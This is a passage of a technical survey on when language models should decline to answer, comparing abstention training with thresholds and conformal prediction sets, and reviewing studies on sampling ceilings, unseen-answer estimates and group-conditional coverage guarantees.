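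### Comparing the two approaches at the same answer rate

Training can improve both a model's answers and its decisions to decline, and a single score mixes the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate the problem with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against 5%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to decline, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

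A model trained to abstain has one answer rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore take selective answering, their term for a threshold added afterwards, and move the threshold until it answers equally many questions. They then compare the error among answers, which at answer rate c splits exactly into

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers every question. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model answered incorrectly.

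Suppose the starting model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 400 answers, 320 of them wrong. That leaves 180 errors in 600 answers, or 30%. Suppose a trained model also declines 400 questions, 320 of which the starting model got wrong, but fixes 40 more errors than it introduces in the remaining 600. It then makes 140 errors, or 23%. The whole difference comes from G_ans, which is zero for a threshold because it doesn't change the answers.

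Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the starting model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for questions declined using a threshold on token probability, but 84.6% for those declined using a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention training beats a good threshold mainly by producing better answers.

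The split may understate how much the model learned about declining from TruthRL, because it classifies every refusal by whether the starting model's answer was right. If the starting model had the right answer but the trained model lost it and declined, the refusal counts as needless, even though the trained model would have answered wrongly.

Their own method, TAPS, separates the two tasks by first training the model for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then adding a threshold. The score that worked best overall came from a correctness probe, which here reads the model's internal state at the end of its response. The table gives the error rate among answered questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. In each row, the threshold methods answer as many questions as the trained method does.

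| Trained method | Its own error | Probe on the starting model | TAPS with a probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0.5 for declining | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, 0 for declining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 for declining | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning trains a model to follow each answer with a statement of whether it is sure, and UCPO adjusts the value of declining during training. Both did worse than a probe on the untrained model. TAPS had lower error than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. This advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error was 5 points lower. On the other two models together, TruthRL's error was 0.3 points lower. These results show that training for accuracy and adding a threshold can match abstention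 training, but not that it is generally more accurate.

The difference in control is larger. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining r, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The three versions of TruthRL, with r set to 0.5, 0 and −0.5, should therefore answer above 75%, 50% and 25% confidence. In eight of nine settings, their answer rates differed by less than five percentage points. This could happen if the model's confidence rarely fell between these levels, but in the ninth setting, Llama on PopQA, the model answered 46% of questions when r was 0.5 and 38% when r was −0.5, the opposite of the expected order.

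In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question when trained with a reward of −1 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. The answer rate dropped abruptly when the reward for declining was raised to −0.9, and changed little at higher rewards. These results suggest that the training reward is a poor way to set the answer rate. The test did not cover open rubrics, because the prompts did not include the reward.

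### Calibrating a trained model

Advocates of conformal methods can reply that training by itself gives no finite-sample bound. The error rates among answers for TruthRL and TAPS are measurements on test questions, and Zhang and colleagues chose the TAPS threshold on its test questions to equalise the answer rates. Lowering the error rate of a model trained to abstain also requires retraining, whereas a user can change a threshold at any time.

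These objections do not rule out training, because conformal guarantees hold however the developer trained the model. The developer can train for accuracy, fix the weights, fit a probe, and then set the threshold on questions not used to train the model or fit the probe. The threshold can control either of the two error rates from the previous section, using the corresponding method.

A binomial bound can certify the error rate of a model with no adjustable threshold, but it doesn't reduce that rate. If the model answers 300 independently drawn calibration questions and gets 45 wrong, the bound puts its error rate on questions it answers at no more than about 19%, with 95% confidence.

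Adding a probe to a model trained to abstain can reduce the error, but only by declining more questions, because the model has produced no answer to the ones it already declined. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, and the combination performed much like TAPS on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better at low answer rates, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's own answer rate. Abstention training may therefore still help a user who wants only a few, highly reliable answers.

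Calibration has to come after training because training changes the scores. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama it often made token probability and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Refitting the probe on the trained model avoided most of this loss. A threshold set before training would lose its guarantee, so the developer has to recalibrate after every change to the weights or the prompt.

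## When a set of answers should give way to abstention

A system that can return several answers may still have to decline. The set may be so long that checking it takes more effort than it saves, though the user can see that it is long. The right answer may also be missing from every sample, in which case a longer set can't help and the user can't see that the answer is missing.

### What a set costs the user

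Chow's rule for single answers extends to sets. As before, a wrong answer costs C and declining costs D. Let c be the cost of checking one candidate, m the number of candidates, and q the probability that the set contains the right answer. Suppose the user recognises the right answer if it is there, and otherwise settles on a wrong one. The system should then return the set when

c·m + (1 − q)·C < D.

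With one candidate and c = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. If C = 10, D = 3 and c = 0.2, a set that contains the right answer with probability q = 0.9 is worth returning if it has fewer than ten candidates. At q = 0.75 the limit is two candidates, and at q = 0.7 or below declining is better than returning even one. A candidate belongs in the set if its probability of being right exceeds c/C, or 2% here, because including it adds c to the loss but avoids a loss of C if it is the right answer.

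The calculation changes if the user can tell when every candidate is wrong. A miss then leaves them where a refusal would have, apart from the time spent checking, so the loss is D instead of C. The condition becomes c·m < q·D, and a set with q = 0.6 is worth returning if it has at most eight candidates. A programmer who can run each candidate against a test can tell when all of them are wrong, but someone who asks for the date of a battle usually can't.

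Conformal prediction does not give q for an individual question, because 1 − α is an average over questions. A developer could estimate q from other questions with answer sets of similar length, but those questions need to be separate from the calibration set.

### Handing the choice to a person

The strictest limit on the size of an answer set is one answer, and *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Split conformal prediction then selects options by the probability the model gives to each option's letter. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and made the threshold strict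 enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets.

One experiment used a robot in an office kitchen with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. One instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was both a plastic bowl and a metal one. With a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When it never asked, it chose the right plan in 62%. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a fixed level, had the same success rate as the first method but asked in 81% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the robot can physically carry out a correct plan, and with the first method it completed the task in only 76% of trials.

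With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the plans were again right 87% of the time, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases. When the confidence score is poor, the robot therefore asks for help more often instead of making more mistakes.

Asking takes little effort in this setting because the person who gave the instruction knows which bowl they meant. The guarantee also assumes that they always choose correctly. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so asking them to choose between two candidates may not help much.

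*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial of whether prediction sets help people. Participants named objects photographed from awkward angles, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. They received no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to match the coverage of the top-three lists, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels, by a statistically significant margin. They were not always faster with conformal sets than without help.

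These results fit the assumption that extra candidates have a downside, but conformal sets are shorter on average than top-three lists and their length also indicates how uncertain the model is. The trial can't show which of these differences helped. Participants also had to choose a label, so the trial did not compare a set with a refusal. They could look at the photograph or sentence and judge for themselves.

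A theoretical analysis, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), points out that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. For example, the two answers in a set could have probabilities of 85% and 5% of being right, or 45% each. The user should probably accept the 85% answer in the first case and look for more evidence in the second, but the set doesn't show which case applies.

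Both experiments gave people 5 to 20 fixed options, so they provide little evidence about sets of free-text answers, which take longer to read and may all be wrong.

### Short sets without the right answer

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how often none of a model's sampled answers is right. The main experiments used three open models (Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,104 questions from six collections. For each question, a model wrote five rephrasings or clarifications and gave ten answers to each, 50 in total. A program grouped the answers by meaning. The method then adds groups to the prediction set, from most to least common, until the set contains more than a certain share of the answers. That share is higher for questions whose answers vary more.

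The target was 90% coverage. The table gives the coverage on test questions, with the average number of distinct answers per set in brackets.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigInst (instructions, some ambiguous) | 93.5% (1.0) | 85.9% (2.3) | 93.5% (2.0) |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% (1.8) | 81.1% (2.3) | 67.8% (1.7) |
| OpenNQ (Google searches) | 70.0% (1.2) | 73.3% (1.6) | 55.6% (1.5) |
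| AmbigQA (searches, some ambiguous) | 66.7% (1.3) | 73.3% (3.9) | 63.3% (2.2) |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 53.3% (1.7) | 48.7% (3.6) | 37.3% (1.9) |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 36.7% (1.8) | 34.0% (2.3) | 20.7% (1.7) |

In 16 of the 18 cases, coverage equaled the sampling ceiling, the share of questions with at least one acceptable sample. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B on AmbigInst, where the ceilings were 100% and 88%. On the other five collections, every ceiling was below 90%, so no threshold could have met the target. The individual figures are uncertain by several percentage points because each test set had only 60 to 150 questions.

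Coverage reached the ceiling because the sets left almost nothing out. A calibration question with no acceptable sample, which I'll call unreachable, receives the worst possible score. If more than about 10% of the calibration questions are unreachable, the threshold for a 90% target usually falls among these scores and admits nearly every answer. In a wider check of 30 combinations of model and collection, with a simpler version of the score, 98% of the sets contained every distinct answer the model had given, so the sets were short only because the models gave few.

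Two TriviaQA questions show the effect on users. When Qwen3-8B had to name the European city with the Museum of Bags and Purses, 36 of its 50 answers were Antwerp and 14 were Madrid. The right answer is Amsterdam, so a user could mistake a set of two wrong cities for a useful shortlist. When the model had to name the director of *Touching the Void* and two other films, 48 of its 50 answers were Kevin Macdonald, which is right, and two other directors appeared once each. The set contained all three names. Unreachable questions push the threshold to a very loose setting, which also lengthens the sets for questions that the model can answer.

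A limit on set length would not prevent most of these misses. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's sets had 1.8 answers on average but missed the right one 63% of the time. If the user can't recognise a miss, the penalties used above average about 6.7 per question for returning the sets, compared with 3 for declining every question.

### More samples and larger models

Taking more samples raises the ceiling only slowly. Azizi compared the ceilings at 5 and 50 answers per question for the 26 combinations that were below 90% with 5. The ceiling rose by 3 to 14 percentage points, mostly from the first few extra answers. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern. On PopQA, no model's ceiling exceeded 57% even with 50 answers.

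A larger model helps more on some collections than on others. With 50 new answers per question from each model, the ceilings were:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigInst | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| AmbigQA | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenNQ | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| PopQA | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| SimpleQA | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| All 2,104 questions | 61.1% | 66.0% |

The small gain on SimpleQA is partly due to the choice of questions, since its developers selected ones that GPT-4 found difficult.

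A system could also pass only the doubtful questions to another model before declining. In a pilot with four smaller models, Azizi passed half of the questions to Phi-4, which raised average coverage from 62% to 67%. Choosing perfectly which questions to pass on would have raised it to 76%, but a score of the first model's uncertainty does not measure whether the second model is more likely to be right. On 14% of the questions, only Phi-4's set contained the correct answer, and on another 6%, only the smaller model's set did.

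### Predicting failure from the question

If a system could recognise unreachable questions in advance, it could decline them without generating 50 answers. It would have some signal to learn from, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Azizi found that, for pairs of the three main models, about 81% of questions were either reachable for both or unreachable for both. If the models failed independently, the figure would be 50–53%.

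Azizi trained a logistic regression to predict from the text of a question whether it is reachable. The system returns sets only for questions that pass this test, and uses only such questions for calibration. Let ρ be the share of the selected questions that are in fact unreachable. Coverage among the selected questions then satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

We get the lower bound from the usual ranking argument by subtracting the unreachable questions that may have been counted as successes. The upper bound holds because no set can cover an unreachable question.

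In a test on 30 combinations of model and collection, the predictor selected 58% of the questions at its normal cutoff. On average, 26.5% of these were unreachable, so coverage among them could be at most 73.5%. A stricter cutoff selected only 19% of the questions, but 16% of those were still unreachable, which limited coverage to at most 84%. The predictor is therefore too weak to reach a 90% target even if the system answers only one question in five.

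Azizi's main comparison looks somewhat better, with 74% coverage among selected questions and 65% overall. However, it leaves out 42 of 120 evaluations, in which the predictor had only one kind of label to learn from or did little better than chance on the calibration questions. A developer who uses those calibration labels to decide whether to keep the predictor can no longer rely on the theorem.

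### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

The answers themselves give more information than the question alone. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. A biologist who keeps finding species that have appeared only once has probably missed many others. In the same way, a model that gives many one-off answers probably has more that it has not yet given. If N₁ distinct answers have appeared exactly once in t samples, the estimated probability that the next sample will be a new answer is

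N₁/t.

Suppose a model is asked for Lincoln's birthplace ten times and answers Hodgenville six times, Springfield twice, and Louisville and Lexington once each. Two of the ten samples are answers that appeared only once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 0.2.

Noorani and colleagues decide whether to keep sampling by estimating how much one more sample would reduce the unseen probability. Their estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of distinct answers that have appeared exactly twice. In the example, only Springfield has appeared exactly twice, so N₂ is 1 and another sample should reduce the unseen probability by about 0.02.

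The formula follows from a calculation of the expected reduction in unseen probability. An answer with probability p is still unseen after t samples with probability (1 − p)^t. The next sample reveals it with probability p, and if it does, the total unseen probability falls by p. The expected reduction is therefore Σ p²(1 − p)^t, summed over all possible answers. The expected number of answers that appear exactly twice is t(t − 1)/2 · Σ p²(1 − p)^(t−2), which is about t²/2 times as large. Multiplying N₂ by 2/t² therefore estimates the expected reduction.

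Noorani and colleagues prove that, if the model's answers followed the true distribution of right answers, the best use of a limited sampling budget would be to keep sampling answers to each question until the expected reduction falls below a cutoff that is the same for every question. The printed algorithm reverses this inequality and stops when the reduction is large. They choose the cutoff on separate calibration questions so that the average number of samples stays within the budget. The estimate of this reduction is unreliable at first because it is zero until some answer has appeared exactly twice. They acknowledge that both estimates can be noisy with very few samples.

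The set can also include an "Everything Else" label, which means that the right answer may not be among those sampled. It has the same role as the fifth option in the robot experiments. Each sampled answer has a score of one minus its estimated probability, and the label has a score of two minus the estimated unseen probability. Items with lower scores enter the set first, so the label comes after all the sampled answers. If the right answer to a calibration question was not sampled, the question receives the label's score.

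The standard threshold then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the right answer or the label covers it. This holds for any target and any number of samples, even if the model's answers do not follow the true distribution. But a set that includes the label rules nothing out and is close to an abstention for the user, so the useful measure is how rarely the system includes it.

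Noorani and colleagues added the same label to Quach and colleagues' method and compared it with their own, with both methods using the same number of samples on average. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% target, their method needed the label in 16% of sets, compared with 70% for Quach and colleagues' method. The rates were 25% and 32% on date puzzles with Llama-3-8B and a 70% target, and 7% and 40% on geometric puzzles with a 60% target. Quach and colleagues' method was not designed to use such a label, so adding it may explain part of the difference.

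### Comparing ways to flag a missing answer

The Good–Turing estimate measures the chance that the model's next answer would be new, not the chance that the right answer is missing. In the museum example, no city appeared only once, so the estimate is zero even though the right answer, Amsterdam, is missing.

Azizi compared four ways of adding a "none of these" label in 29 combinations of model and collection, with 50 sampled answers per question. The target coverage was 90%, and a question counted as covered if the set contained an acceptable answer or if the label correctly indicated that no sampled answer was acceptable. Without any label, coverage was 65%.

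| Method | Sets with the label | Labels that were correct | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azizi's trained detector | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Variation among answers to the same wording | 51% | 48% | 92% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| Calibration step of Noorani and colleagues | 85% | 38% | 99% |

The detector is a logistic regression on 15 features, such as the sizes of the two largest groups of answers and the share of answers that were refusals. Azizi trained it on the other combinations, which could include the same questions answered by a different model. It gave an unreachable question a higher risk score than a reachable one 78% of the time, or 75% when the training data excluded every model from the same family.

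About a third of the questions were unreachable, so labels placed at random would be correct about a third of the time. The two Good–Turing methods did only slightly better. The calibration step of Noorani and colleagues added the label to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations, probably because many unreachable questions had an estimate of zero and so shared the worst possible score. The threshold could then include the label for enough of them only by including it for every question.

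Azizi did not reproduce the rule for further sampling, so the comparison does not test Noorani and colleagues' full method. Few answers appear exactly once among 50 samples, whereas Noorani and colleagues used average budgets of 7 to 30 samples in their main tests. The comparison still shows that the Good–Turing estimate is a poor warning sign when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answers.

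### How many questions need a flag

The sampling ceiling determines how many unreachable questions a system must flag. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions are reachable and the target is 90%. Even if the sets keep the right answer to all 600, the system must also flag at least 300 of the 400 unreachable questions, since

(0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

If the sets contain the right answer for only 90% of the reachable questions, they cover 540, and the system must flag 360 of the 400 unreachable ones, or 90%. Sets that omit the right answer and unreachable questions that aren't flagged both count toward the same 10% error allowance.

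The next table returns to the first case, with 300 correct flags, and shows how the result depends on the share of flags that are correct. It assumes the user treats every flagged set as a refusal. The last column uses the earlier costs and assumes two candidates per set.

| Share of flags that are correct | Questions flagged | Reachable questions flagged | Unflagged sets with the right answer | Average cost |
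| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 86% | 2.2 |
| 57% | 526 | 226 | 79% | 2.8 |
| 40% (random flags) | 750 | 450 | 60% | 3.4 |

All three systems meet the 90% target, because a flagged set that contains the right answer still counts as a success. But random flags don't make the unflagged sets more reliable, and they lead to a higher penalty than the 3 per question for declining everything. A detector whose flags are correct 57% of the time does slightly better than declining everything, although it withholds the right answer to 226 questions. As with the joint error, meeting the target does not show how often the unflagged sets are right. In Azizi's test, the detector's figures imply that at least about 86% of the unflagged sets contained an acceptable answer.

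These calculations suggest that the system should first check for signs that the right answer is missing, and decline or search for more information if the risk is high. It should consider the length of the set only after this check. Azizi's detector test partly follows this order. It sets the answer threshold using only reachable calibration questions, so that unreachable ones cannot loosen it, and sets the flag threshold on separate questions.

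### What further tests would need to show

The comparison of detectors comes from a single preprint on models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters and questions with short answers. A pilot with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using only 30 test questions from each of three collections, showed no sign of improvement. The system added the label to 82% of sets, and only 36% of those labels were correct.

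The ceilings also depend on the matching rule. Azizi used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to review 4,118 questions for which the rule had found no acceptable answer, and the model found one for 168 of them. This raised the ceilings by at most five percentage points. Azizi did not similarly review the answers the rule had accepted, and the rule is lenient, so the true ceilings could be lower.

Leading models have more factual knowledge than these small ones, so their ceilings on the same questions are probably higher. The errors reported for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience suggest that hard factual questions remain a problem, but that test counts one answer per question, and several samples could contain more right answers. Repeating Azizi's test on current leading models, with and without a search tool, would show how much of the problem remains. The new test should include the full sampling method of Noorani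 and colleagues. It should also report the share of questions flagged and the share of flags that are correct, since a system that flags everything can still have a high success rate.

A trial with people would also need to include unreachable questions. Participants could receive a single answer with a confidence figure, a set, a set with a "none of these" label, or a refusal. They would be free to look for the answer elsewhere. If most people shown Antwerp and Madrid reject both, a wrong set harms them little more than a refusal would, and even unreliable sets may be worth returning. If most people choose one of the two cities, the system should decline much more often.

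## Whether a guarantee on average is enough

Most of the methods described so far can meet their target while failing on the same kind of question again and again. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that a system covers 99% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones. Its coverage is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90,

so it meets a 90% target. Of the 100 misses in 1,000 questions, 92 fall on the 200 hard ones. Someone who asks mainly hard questions, such as a patient with a rare disease, has little more than an even chance of an acceptable output, and the figure of 90% gives no hint of this.

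Such gaps occur in practice. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* applied basic claim filtering, with one threshold and a coverage target of 80%, to Gemma-3-12B's answers in eight categories. Coverage was 88% for films but 65% for artworks.

### Why no method can guarantee 90% for every question

A developer with a finite calibration set cannot remedy this by guaranteeing 90% coverage for each question separately, unless they make further assumptions or accept useless outputs. Vladimir Vovk showed this in 2012, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues in 2021.

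The argument goes roughly like this. If a question makes up one in a million of those that users ask, a calibration set of 1,000 questions has at most a 0.1% chance of containing it. In a second world, identical to ours except that the right answer to this question is y, a method that works in every possible world must include y at least 90% of the time. But if the question is missing from the calibration set, the developer has the same data in both worlds, so the method returns the same output. So in our world it must include y at least 89.9% of the time, even though y is wrong.

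The same reasoning applies to every other possible answer. On a four-option question, the sets would hold about 3.6 options on average, the same number you would need if you picked options at random. For claim filtering, the second world is one in which every claim in the answer is false, so the filter would have to delete the whole answer about 90% of the time.

The argument fails if the same questions recur often, because the developer can then calibrate on each one. It also fails if similar questions are known to have similar scores, but that is an assumption about the data.

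A developer might settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 20% of questions, whatever defines the group. Aiming for 98% coverage overall achieves this, since misses on 2% of all questions are at most 10% of such a group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. To guarantee coverage within groups without setting the overall target so high, the developer has to specify which groups matter.

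### Calibrating each group separately

Once the groups are fixed, the developer can run the standard procedure separately on each group, using that group's own calibration questions and threshold. The ranking argument then holds within each group, so the guarantee is exact for each one. Azizi does this with a single group, the questions that a classifier predicts are answerable.

Equal coverage does not reduce the number of errors. In the opening example, separate calibration at 90% would cause 80 misses on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, so the total would still be 100 and most users would be worse off. To protect them, the developer could keep 99% coverage for easy questions and require 90% for hard ones. Overall coverage would rise to about 97%, but hard questions would get longer sets or shorter answers.

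Groups can also overlap. Suppose 1,000 medical questions include 100 in Spanish, and the system covers 54% of those 100 and 94% of the other 900. Coverage on medical questions is then 90%. Coverage on Spanish questions can also be 90% if it is high enough on the non-medical ones. Separate calibration could treat Spanish medical questions as their own group, but the number of such combinations grows quickly, and each needs its own checked answers.

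### One threshold function for all questions

In their 2024 paper on enhanced conformal methods for language models, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès fit a single threshold function to all the calibration data. As in basic claim filtering, each calibration answer contributes one number, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The threshold for question x is a weighted sum of the question's features, Φ(x)ᵀβ. One feature might be 1 for medical questions and 0 otherwise, and another might be the length of the prompt.

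Quantile regression finds the weights β by minimising an asymmetric penalty. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which an answer's number exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which the threshold exceeds the number. If the threshold were the same for every question, the 90th percentile would minimise the total penalty. With features, the fit approximates a 90th percentile that varies with the question.

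The guarantee holds because no small change in β can lower the total penalty at the best fit. Raising the threshold slightly for medical questions only would, for each unit of increase, lower the penalty by 0.9 for every medical answer above the threshold and raise it by 0.1 for every one at or below it. If more than a tenth were above, the change would lower the total penalty, so the fit could not have been the best one. The new question's true score is unknown, so it takes part in the fit with a trial score, and its threshold is the largest trial score that does not exceed the fitted value. By exchangeability, the new question is no more likely than the others to be one of those above the threshold.

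In general, for every non-negative weighting f that is a weighted sum of the features,

E[f(X) · 1{no false claim kept}] / E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 otherwise, this is a guarantee for the medical group. If f is 1 everywhere, it is the marginal guarantee. Both guarantees hold exactly for finite samples, and the groups may overlap. The Spanish medical questions have their own guarantee only if the developer adds a feature for them.

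Better scores let the filter keep more text, so Cherian and colleagues also learn how to combine several confidence signals into one claim score. The fitted threshold function passes exactly through a few calibration points, usually as many as there are weights in β. Solving a system of linear equations therefore gives the change in the threshold that a small change in the scores would cause. Training on separate data can then adjust the score so that the filter keeps more claims after calibration.

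### A weaker guarantee for harder questions

On some questions even a good filter has to delete nearly everything to reach 90%. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the error level α(x) rise for such questions. On separate data, they learn which level would preserve a chosen share of the claims, and then calibrate with that level in place of the fixed α. The guarantee becomes

E[f(X) · (1{no false claim kept} − (1 − α(X)))] ≥ 0,

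which means that answers are free of false claims at least as often as their stated levels imply, on average over each chosen group.

A level that varies between answers is useful only if the user sees it. One biography might be labelled as having a 90% probability that all its claims are correct, and another 65%. If the developer includes bands of the stated level among the features, answers labelled 60–70% will be fully correct about that often or more. The 65% is still an average over similar answers, so it does not describe that particular biography.

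Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that a variable error level is unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as medicine. The objection is fair if the number is hidden or users ignore it. But a stated 65% is more informative than a nominal 90% that is really 54% for the user's kind of question, and a hospital could reject any answer whose stated percentage is below its minimum.

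Cherian and colleagues tested their method on medical questions and on short biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and judged their claims against reference answers or Wikipedia passages. Noh and colleagues reran the method on 2,000 answers from each dataset, using 1,500 of them for calibration. With the level fixed at 80%, the method kept 56% of the claims in the medical answers and 19% of those in the biographies, compared with 6% and 2% for a single threshold. The medical answers contained 17 claims on average and the biographies 27, which helps explain why the single threshold removed so much.

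In the same test, coverage was 76% for medical questions that asked for information and 85% for those that asked what to do. Noh and colleagues blame the linear threshold function as too simple for such groups. This explanation is only partly convincing, because membership of any group can be used as a feature, and the theorem then covers that group. When *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* gave the method its eight categories as features, average coverage was above the 80% target in all of them.

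When Noh and colleagues let the level vary on the biographies, 72% of the filtered answers had no false claim and the filter kept 26% of the claims. Their own method, at a fixed 90% level, kept 28%. The variable-level method had stated lower levels for many answers, so the 72% does not break its guarantee. Users need to know whether the stated levels also average about 72%, but Noh and colleagues do not report that average. Still, their own method kept slightly more claims at a much stricter level, which is evidence that a better score can reduce the need for looser levels.

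### Answer sets with a threshold for each question

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same quantile regression to sets of sampled answers. A separate model, the verifier, gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A calibration question's score is the lowest loss among its correct answers. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), uses features of the question to predict how high this score may be, and keeps every sampled answer whose loss is below the predicted value.

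On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave five answers per question. The threshold depended on two features, the average loss T of the five answers and T squared, so it was looser for questions whose answers all looked poor. The table shows results for a 90% target, with the questions divided into fifths by T.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst fifth | Answers per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
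| One threshold for all | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.4 |
| Fitted threshold without conformal correction | 90.1% | 86.1% | 2.2 |
| CFC, full sets | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| CFC, trimmed sets | 90.2% | 86.4% | 1.5 |
| Best-rated answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

The single threshold kept nearly all the answers to most questions and rejected nearly all the answers to the hard ones. Across questions, the verifier's losses evidently depend more on the question than on which answer is right, and a threshold that varies with T corrects for this. But returning only the best-rated answer did better than CFC on every measure in the table. Ye and colleagues prefer coverage close to the target, but a user would hardly object to 96% coverage from a single answer. The fitted threshold without any correction also did almost as well as CFC, so most of the gain comes from the features. The correction mattered more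 in a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, where it raised coverage in the worst group from 84% to 89%.

The worst fifth is below 90%, which does not contradict the theorem because the theorem only covers weightings built from 1, T and T². A weighting that is 1 inside one fifth and 0 outside it cannot be built from these, so the guarantee for the fifths is only approximate. An exact guarantee would need an indicator for each fifth as a feature.

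On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues use two groups, one of which contains roughly the hardest 7.5% of questions. They rated difficulty by how much the sampled answers varied and by the highest verifier loss. At an 80% target, coverage in the worse-covered group was 65% with a single threshold and 76.3% with CFC using full sets, a more cautious version of CFC, or the fitted threshold without correction. These three methods likely fell short because fewer than 80% of the hard questions had a correct answer among the samples, and the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer to keep.

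Ye and colleagues present CFC with trimmed sets as the most efficient version, which drops every answer sampled after the best-rated one. The trimming happens after calibration, so the theorem does not cover it, and overall coverage on TriviaQA fell to 76.2%. Their claim that conditional thresholds also give smaller sets than a single threshold holds only in some settings. In the simulation, conditional thresholds gave sets of 15.5 answers instead of 16.7 at a 90% target, but 7.5 instead of 6.0 at a 70% target.

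The more cautious version, CFC-PAC, aims slightly above the target so that coverage is sufficient for all but a share δ of calibration sets. Despite the name "PAC conditional coverage", its bound is an average over all questions and doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular group. The simulations use δ = 0.9, so, read literally, the bound has to hold for only one calibration set in ten. The proof also has a gap. The method penalizes large weights β, which can lower coverage, but the proof starts from a guarantee for the version without this penalty.

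### Several models as scorers and a threshold for each group

MACI, a method from Noh and colleagues, again uses claim filtering and separate calibration. Three models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3) each estimate the probability that a claim is true. MACI takes a weighted average of their estimates, with weights chosen on separate data to let through few false claims while keeping most true ones.

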